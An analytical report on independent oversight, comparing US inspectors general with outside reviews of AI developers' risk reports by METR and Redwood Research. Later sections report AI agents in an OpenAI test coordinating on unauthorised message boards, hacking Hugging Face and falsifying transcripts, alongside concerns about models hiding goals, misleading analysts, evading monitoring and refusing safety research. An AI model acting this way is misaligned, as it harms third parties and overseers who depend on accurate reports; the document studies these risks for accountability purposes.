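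In August 2021, the inspector general's office announced a broader review of how FDA used accelerated approval, which would include aducanumab as one case among several. The office's first report, in September 2022, covered the trials that companies must run after an accelerated approval. About a third of the drug applications with unfinished trials had at least one trial past its planned completion date. In a second report, in January 2025, the office examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about how FDA had used the procedure for three of them, including aducanumab.

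The wider scope let the inspector general compare 24 drugs and show that most of them did not raise the same concerns. A review of one approval might have blamed a few people for a practice that was common across the agency, or missed that it was rare. But the public waited three and a half years for an answer about one drug. Biogen had announced a year before the second report that it was giving up on aducanumab. If major AI models appear about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, a developer could release 11 more in three and a half years.

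The request also covered Biogen only indirectly. Woodcock asked about her own agency's dealings with the company, and both reports assessed how FDA used its procedure. Neither audited Biogen's claim that the drug worked.

### The chemical risk assessments

In 2021, several scientists who assessed new chemicals at the Environmental Protection Agency complained to its inspector general. They alleged that managers had altered their risk assessments to play down or omit hazards, and had retaliated when they objected.

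A complaint like this lets the inspector general obtain successive drafts and internal messages that the public cannot see, then ask each manager to explain each change. But it is much easier to establish who deleted a cancer warning than whether the warning was right. A manager may have overruled the scientist to please a manufacturer, or because the evidence was weak. To determine which, the inspector general's office needs its own toxicologists or outside experts with no stake in the answer.

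In September 2024, the inspector general reported that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists. This finding supports the scientists' account of how the agency treated dissent, but it does not establish that any particular edit was wrong. An auditor without scientific training can prove retaliation more easily than a wrongful edit, because personnel records show what happened to an employee and when. An inspector general who investigated altered AI test results would probably have the same difficulty judging whether the changes were wrong.

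### Who investigates the inspectors general?

Complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff go to the Integrity Committee. Four of its six members are inspectors general, and the other two come from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. The committee's final reports have sometimes contradicted its investigators without explanation.

The committee has few staff of its own. A programme manager sorts the complaints and sends the relevant ones to a review group, which includes a lawyer for the committee and representatives of the Justice Department and the Office of Special Counsel. Possible crimes go to the Justice Department, and retaliation and other prohibited personnel practices go to the Special Counsel. If the committee decides to investigate a remaining complaint, it asks another inspector general's office to do the work and reimburses that office's costs.

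From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints and completed 15 investigations, GAO found. Only 460 cases reached the review group.

The committee can consider only allegations against inspectors general, certain senior members of their staff, and the Special Counsel and Deputy Special Counsel. Many of the people who wrote to it may have been complaining about an agency or an ordinary employee. Others sent messages that the programme manager considered too irrelevant or unsupported to pursue. The figures therefore do not show that the committee ignored thousands of good complaints.

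Nobody checked the programme manager's decisions. The committee's standards required a lawyer to review every complaint marked as frivolous, but in January 2021 the committee's chair left the decision to the programme manager alone, and the lawyers did not document the change. If each of the 460 cases came from one complaint, 15,785 complaints went no further. If the manager wrongly discarded 1% of those, the committee missed about 158 cases, a third as many as it reviewed. An independent reader could estimate the actual error rate from a random sample of a few hundred discarded complaints.

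The law allows 150 days for an investigation, but the five that GAO examined, which may not be typical, took between 427 and 1,246 days. The investigating offices also failed to send required monthly updates in 37 of 90 instances.

Inspectors general also fund the committee that investigates them. It belongs to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which gets most of its money from a levy on its members' budgets and set aside $1.3 million for the committee in 2025. Because more than 70 members share the levy, no single inspector general gains much financial influence from it, but the members as a group have an interest in not being investigated too vigorously.

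Public money would not necessarily make the council more secure. In September 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds due to the council, which effectively closed it for more than a month. The Congressional Research Service reports that the closure took offline a shared library of inspectors general's reports, several offices' websites, and the forms for reporting fraud. Withholding the funds was enough to stop some allegations from arriving, without the budget office or an agency interfering with any investigation.

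### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general, by the Congressional Research Service's count, without giving Congress the required notice. When asked why, he said that some people thought some of them were unfair or were not doing their job, and called the removals "a very standard thing to do".

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February. According to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, the government answered that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before dismissing them. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, sided with the president in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025). He argued that the Constitution makes removal at will the overwhelming default for executive officials, and that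 the narrow exceptions did not cover these posts.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the president had broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general who sued. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days in the job "is not irreparable harm". If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress the required notice and dismissed them again a month later.

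The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the lawsuit as ongoing despite the ruling. Meanwhile, in 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, as CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports. That rule limited the president's grounds for dismissal, while the Inspector General Act mainly requires notice and an explanation. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how the decision affects Congress's ability to protect inspectors general.

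The notice rule now looks like weak protection for an auditor. It gives Congress a month to object before an inspector general leaves, but the president dismissed officials without waiting that month, and they were not reinstated. Inspectors general who remain have reason to wonder whether they will lose their jobs over an unwelcome report, and that lowers *r* even if nobody threatens them.

It is harder to say how much oversight has suffered. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, which found that some offices published far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the past. Those offices may have lost staff and money as well as their leaders, and many posts remained vacant. A count of reports also cannot show whether the remaining auditors became more cautious about what they wrote.

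### When could an inspector general reach an AI developer?

An inspector general oversees one agency's programmes and operations, and so can reach an AI developer only through the developer's dealings with that agency. Even a fully protected inspector general has no general power to check what a private company tells the public.

Inspectors general have the clearest reach over developers that receive federal money, because they can examine contractors and grant recipients. The National Archives' inspector general, for example, has audited how the agency managed certain recipients' use of its grants. A developer that sells a model to an agency could therefore have to produce the test results behind the claims it made to win the contract. Its employees would also gain some protection, because federal law generally lets employees of contractors and grant recipients complain to an inspector general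 if their employer punishes them for reporting serious wrongdoing connected with the contract or grant.

A false statement to an agency can bring a developer within an inspector general's reach even if no money changes hands. It is a federal crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to an agency about something material within its jurisdiction. If a developer gave the government a safety report from which its staff had deliberately removed failed tests, an inspector general might investigate, and would have to tell the Attorney General if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. But honest mistakes and sincerely held optimistic judgments are not crimes, and many doubtful safety claims would be one or the other.

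Regulation alone is a much weaker basis. Laguarda describes two cases in which appeals courts stopped inspectors general from acting as regulators. In *Burlington Northern* (1993), the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board issued a subpoena for a routine audit of whether a railway had paid its taxes. The court refused to enforce the subpoena because checking compliance was the board's job, and an inspector general who took it over would lose objectivity. In *Truckers United for Safety* (2001), the Department of Transportation's inspector general joined agency staff in investigating whether trucking companies followed safety rules. The court held that the law did not authorise this, although Congress later widened that inspector general's powers.

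Other courts have been more permissive when an inspector general was looking for misuse of public money or testing an agency's performance. One upheld subpoenas to members of the public in an investigation into alleged misuse of Agriculture Department funds. Another let an inspector general use a subpoena to assess how well an agency ran its programme, even though the method resembled the agency's own checks. The purpose of an inquiry can therefore matter more than whose documents the inspector general seeks.

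The table applies these principles to AI developers. It is only a rough guide, because the rulings concerned railways, trucking and farm programmes, and a particular inspector general may have extra powers.

| Developer's connection with an agency | What an inspector general could probably examine | What would probably stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it a model | Test results, bills and promises connected with the contract | Safety claims about products the agency did not buy |
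| Receives a grant | Use of the money and reports to the agency | Unrelated safety work |
| Gives it safety information without payment | Suspected deliberate lies, and how the agency used the information | An honest but mistaken judgment about risk |
| Must follow its rules | Whether the agency enforces the rules properly | Routine checks of the developer's compliance |
| None | Nothing | Everything, including published safety claims |

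Congress could extend an inspector general's reach by law, as it did for the Department of Transportation. Laguarda thinks Congress should generally avoid doing so. He calls it "parallel enforcement" when an inspector general and the agency pursue the same target, usually a company or person outside the government, and gives examples from ten agencies.

Laguarda mainly objects that an inspector general who helps enforce an agency's rules cannot judge that enforcement impartially. The Justice Department made the same point in a 1989 legal opinion on the Department of Labor. An inspector general is supposed to criticise how an agency investigates the companies it regulates, and cannot do so properly while also responsible for those investigations. Laguarda adds that such work takes time away from overseeing the agency. It may also confuse potential whistleblowers, who could hesitate to report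 an agency's enforcement staff to an office that works alongside them.

There are reasonable arguments against Laguarda's view. Inspectors general have trained investigators, and a fraud by a company can be hard to separate from the agency's failure to notice it. Their council says they may assist an agency if this would reduce fraud or waste and would not compromise later reviews. Laguarda replies that each inspector general decides which assistance is acceptable, without a clear standard. His evidence is the law's text, its history and examples of joint work, which can explain why independence might suffer but not measure how much it has.

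The objection is strongest where the agency's own judgment is most likely to need checking. If Congress told the Commerce Department's inspector general to help the department's AI testing centre check developers' safety claims, the inspector general would gain access to the companies and perhaps expose some false claims. But if a whistleblower later alleged that the centre had overlooked a dangerous ability in a model, the complaint would go to an office that had helped with the test.

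## What do the published reviews of AI companies' risk reports show?

An inspector general can rarely examine an AI developer's published safety claims, but some developers have invited outsiders to do so. The most complete public record concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed all or part of three of Anthropic's risk reports and published its objections and how each side responded to the other. These documents are the closest thing in AI to a public record of review, rebuttal and revision.

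### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky. It covers the risk that Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might commit sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They describe the exercise as practice for reports that Anthropic's own policy may later require.

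Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review of the report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR wrote the external review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the report, the internal team had access to all the information the report's authors had. The team disagreed with some of their framings but accepted their conclusion.

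METR also accepted the conclusion, but the two endorsements are not fully separate. METR read a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. A few METR staff had also given informal feedback on earlier drafts of the report, so they faced a mild self-review threat when METR reviewed it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave METR. Anthropic sent a draft on 20 August, including the passages it planned to redact. It also sent sample data from its earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that the model had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and could ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, what it had observed in an early version of the model.

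METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, including that the company had withheld no essential information about the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

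*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the use of a checklist and an employee interview as a good way to ease fears that developers lie about their safety testing. The method is promising, but one interview gives little protection. Suppose one answer on the checklist was false and 10% of the relevant employees knew it. An interview with one of them chosen at random would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and METR would need 22 interviews to raise that chance to 90%. Even then, the employee would have to be willing to contradict the company.

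The checklist did expose a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes a model produces while it works through a problem. The answer mattered because both Anthropic and METR used those notes as evidence about the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that "internal miscommunications" on this subject came to light only through METR's questions, and that working with METR helped speed up changes in its practices.

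This is good evidence that an outsider can find faults that insiders have missed, even when the insiders know far more. But METR found the mistake by asking a company that was willing to look again. A dishonest developer could have repeated its first answer. METR warned that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

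### Objections and replies in the pilot

METR kept three objections that it classed as significant, meaning they created real uncertainty about part of the argument without overturning the conclusion. It thought Opus 4 might pursue unwanted goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning. It also thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule out that the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Finally, METR wanted Anthropic to explain how the company had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

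An earlier version of the review contained six significant and 17 minor objections. The published version contains three significant and nine minor ones, and some of these are new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. METR says that Anthropic addressed many of them but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic repaired a weak argument, showed METR private evidence, or persuaded METR that it had misunderstood something.

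Bowman and colleagues' reply is also general, and less specific than David Smith's rebuttal to his investigators. They write that they largely agree with both reviews but do not endorse every concern, and that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They preferred to publish the report rather than wait for consensus. They do not say in their reply which concerns they reject, and the report has no point-by-point response to the reviewers.

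They had reason to hurry because the review had taken more than nine weeks, and Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. If reviewers and authors had argued until they agreed, the report might have described only models that most customers no longer used.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that it would make the redacted text available to some external reviewers, which suggests that it published the report before they had finished. METR received its copy on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March.

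METR published a separate review of each version of Anthropic's report, under the same title. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version and contains eight significant and 15 minor objections, while the March review contains six significant and nine minor ones. Unlike in the pilot, both reviews list every objection that METR removed, usually with the sentence from Anthropic's report that prompted it. METR (2026) recommends the February review because it assesses the report as METR originally received it.

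One of the removed objections was that unwanted goals could plausibly arise in stages of training besides reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic's argument in the February version had focused mainly on reinforcement learning. In March, METR dropped the objection and raised its rating of the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree".

METR's overall opinion of the report was the same in both reviews. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide unwanted goals from the company's tests. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

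METR's review probably caused the revisions. METR says that Anthropic revised the report in response to its review and their correspondence, and Anthropic made changes that resolved eight specific objections within a week of receiving the draft. Anthropic's internal team was also reviewing the report, though, and may have raised some of the same points. The Phoenix record was much less clear about who had influenced whom.

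It is harder to tell how Anthropic satisfied METR. Two of the minor objections were that Anthropic had not explained the reasoning behind a sentence. Anthropic could have added the reasoning or deleted the sentence, and METR's list would look the same either way. A reader can rule out only redaction among the four kinds of change that auditors and their subjects make to drafts. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version in content, though not necessarily in wording.

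A developer can edit its evidence before any review begins, as an objection that METR kept illustrates. Anthropic reported that none of 16 surveyed staff thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. But according to the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

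The share of respondents who said yes fell from 31% to zero after the follow-up, and the risk report gave only the second figure. Those who first said yes may have misread the question. But METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and said that Anthropic's phrasing somewhat overstated the result. If a company questions only the people who gave the unwelcome answer, it will miss mistakes in the other direction.

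### Redactions and private answers

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report and marked each with a footnote. METR read all five and concluded that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It had minor complaints that Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and had given "public safety" as the reason for redacting another where METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

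In the pilot, METR had gone further and asked Anthropic to summarise two redactions that affected METR's conclusions. One concerned how much more computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than to train its predecessor. Anthropic agreed to tell readers that it had given METR an estimate, but not to publish the estimate itself. METR thought this was appropriate, although it could not directly verify the estimate.

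An outside opinion like this would have helped in the Commerce Department's dispute with its inspector general over redactions. But METR judged only the redactions. It did not assess whether the public should also have had the information that Anthropic sent METR but never included in the report.

Some of this private information changed the review. The February document marks three objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, Anthropic explained privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but they don't know what it is.

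Anthropic also had power over the review. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it checked METR's text for confidential information, and METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Because the two were still piloting the process, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

If developers can veto reviews, the published ones can understate how often reviewers are critical. Suppose METR reviewed 100 reports and strongly criticised 20, and the developers vetoed half of the critical reviews. Only 10 of the 90 published reviews, or 11%, would be critical, compared with 20% of all the reviews. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked why if the review had never appeared.

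### A conclusion without enough evidence

In May 2026, METR published a harsher verdict on one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and offered too few answer choices. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

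METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. This is reasonable, but "METR agrees the risk is very low" would be a misleading summary, because METR's agreement supports the claim as of May, not Anthropic's decision to make it in February.

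METR again wrote two reviews, one of the original section and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It again recommended the first review, so its criticism remains prominent even if Anthropic has since corrected the text.

### OpenAI's approval of a review

OpenAI kept tighter control over a review that METR published in October 2025. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers trained it further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. They asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. METR did not assess the model as a whole or say whether OpenAI should release it.

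OpenAI decided in advance to consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, that concerned better or additional tests, and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. These limits made the advice practical, but they also excluded any fault that would take a month to investigate. In the Yellow Book's terms, the audited party had influenced the scope of the work.

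METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. The table follows its own count of what OpenAI did.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI says it adopted nine recommendations, not eight. METR does not explain the difference, but OpenAI may have counted an urgent recommendation that METR classed as partially addressed. The eight include the other five urgent recommendations, so OpenAI implemented only three of the 11 less urgent ones. It told METR why it rejected the rest.

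The partially addressed recommendation was that OpenAI state clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers it seriously dangerous. OpenAI answered that it used a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model is below those thresholds.

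METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. The original text described how OpenAI had responded about the thresholds, including differences between an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the discussion of these differences because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed it, but disclosed this in a footnote and said the removal had not changed its conclusions.

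The deletion was small, but it removed part of the record of edits on the point where METR was least satisfied. Drafts can contain secrets, so OpenAI may apply the same rule to every reviewer. But a developer that treats all drafts as confidential can prevent an auditor from showing how a claim changed. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR publish sentences from one version of its report alongside the objections that METR later withdrew.

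### Four companies and no approval right

By May 2026, METR had negotiated better terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

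METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies still had considerable influence. Any company could have left the project without public notice until it approved the release of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had withdrawn. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR told readers about this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without readers being told.

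METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers and regulators might have found them useful. METR stands by its conclusions and describes the project as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

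Ending the approval right made METR's findings more likely to survive to publication (*s*), but METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies may have made it less likely to write them down (*r*). Readers lose nothing when METR leaves out a weak and irrelevant criticism, but METR alone decides which criticisms those are, and it knows that the companies would prefer it to leave criticisms out.

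A commenter on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right as long as access is voluntary, because a company that refuses to take part gives up an outside opinion but leaves METR without the evidence for its work.

The table compares the companies' power over four of METR's publications.

| Publication | Company's power | Known effect |
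|---|---|---|
| Review of gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | METR removed a reference to an earlier draft |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot, October 2025 | Anthropic checked it before publication | None |
| Reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic checked them and could veto them | METR reworded one minor objection |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies controlled their own information and could leave without notice, but could not block the report | Companies removed some details without public notice |

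A reviewer who needs less from a developer can avoid most of these terms, but will usually see less. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The company clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Reviewers in that position can find a gap in the argument, but they would probably not have discovered that a company had misunderstood its own training, as METR did by pressing Anthropic for details. On-site investigations give reviewers more access but also make them more dependent on the developer.

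### What readers can check

Readers can check most of METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. They can look up the sentences METR quotes, decide whether its objections are fair, compare the February and March ratings, and find the first round of survey answers in the system card. The only thing they have to take on trust is that the survey was reported honestly.

Readers have to trust METR about anything that only METR saw, including the redacted passages and the private explanations, and about the claim that the companies' edits did not affect its conclusions. METR has given some reason for trust by disclosing facts that embarrass it, such as the single interview and the unflattering claims it left out. But METR wrote every outside review of Anthropic's reports described here, so any blind spot it has could affect all of them. A second reviewer with the same access would make such a blind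 spot easier to detect.

Both METR and the public have to trust the developers to have supplied complete and accurate records. Anthropic's employees provide a partial check. The company let its technical staff read the redacted parts of the pilot report, and METR asked it to show them the checklist answers as well. With that access, many employees could recognize a false statement. METR also asked whether anyone had raised concerns internally, but it had to rely on Anthropic's own statement that it had received no reports that it had broken its safety policy in relation to sabotage.

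Anthropic could, with little effort, make its revisions much easier to check by publishing the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report side by side, with the same redactions in both. Readers could then see whether it had answered each objection with new evidence, a better argument or a deletion.

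## On what terms have outside assessors worked inside AI companies?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports mainly from documents and answers that Anthropic sent. Since the summer of 2026, METR and a few other organisations have also sent people to work inside developers' offices, where they can see far more. Their contracts limit what they may investigate, whom they may talk to and what they may publish, some much more strictly than others.

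### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their 26 August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms they worked under as well as their findings.

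The assessors had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra visits improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the assessors had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way cannot show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The assessors already had some of these.

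The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also found that they had mistaken the name of one important agent for the name of a project phase.

OpenAI issued the last invitation after the investigators described the gaps in an earlier version of their report. An auditor who names missing evidence gives a developer some reason to supply it, because the gap will otherwise appear in the published report, but OpenAI could still have refused.

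OpenAI also chose the period under investigation. The period began on 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to one of its systems, and ended on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Hugging Face's own account supports the end date. The investigators had no mandate to check the start date.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, since many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve as instructed, but it was also the one most likely to shift some blame away from OpenAI.

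More importantly, the investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the planned remedies were adequate, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI had said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The investigators' terms gave them no way to test this allegation. Readers of their careful account of one incident could easily assume that they had looked for others.

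### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to several million tokens. If the average were five million tokens, or a little under four million words, one person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 250 hours for each transcript. The three investigators had six days for about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on that model. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not query it.

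METR took no payment, but the work depended on free use of OpenAI's model, worth about $400,000. OpenAI also switched off filters that had obstructed the investigators' analysis of hacking material, and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts had the average length invented here for illustration, the higher limit would cut the time for a single pass through all of them from about two hours and 40 minutes to 16 minutes. OpenAI's quota therefore affected how many questions about the data the investigators could pursue during a two-day visit.

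Wijk and colleagues judged the model significantly less reliable at analysis than human researchers. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for them to check thoroughly. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model's summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another copy of the model review the episode, and its review suggested that the summary might have made the action sound *too* worrying. A single case is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if copies of a model share a blind spot.

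Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have caught one. The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

These problems mainly lower *d*, the chance that an auditor finds an existing fault. Even an honest investigator cannot report something the model left out of its summary and nobody else read. The model could also cause false alarms, and the investigators suspected that its summaries exaggerated how well the agents had coordinated.

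Still, *d* would probably have been lower without the model, because three people could have read only a tiny fraction of the evidence. A better remedy would have been to add a different reader, such as another developer's openly available model. The investigators could have run it on OpenAI's own machines so that no records left the building. That model might have been less capable, but it would probably have made some different mistakes.

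### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used its internal research model.

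At the top of the public report, the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI removed something important, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about it. If they could not agree, the investigators could still change the statement so that readers would at least know something important was missing. Readers therefore have to trust the investigators, rather than OpenAI, to judge what was important.

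The statement does not cover the changes the investigators made to the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments, and readers cannot see those changes. Wijk and colleagues also say they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, they say, although they stand by their conclusions. As with METR's Frontier Risk Report, such a worry can lower *r*, the chance that an auditor reports a known fault, even if the developer removes nothing.

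Another exercise at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

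Secrecy is easier to defend here, because a detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker. That reason becomes less convincing once the developer has fixed the weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

### OpenAI's report on the same day

OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face incident on the same day as the investigators published theirs. OpenAI had read the investigators' work and drew on it. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms did not include confirming its claims.

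OpenAI supplied the transcripts and message data for the outside investigation, which in turn informed OpenAI's own account, so agreement between the two reports should not count as independent confirmation. Publishing both on the same day could also make the investigators appear to endorse statements they had never read. Their work provides no check on OpenAI's account of the later compromise of its systems or the adequacy of its remedies.

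### Three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Balesni says he also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing any. Korbak believed he was really fired for warning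 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

OpenAI denied that it had fired them for raising concerns. In its statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive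 details from materials before sharing them.

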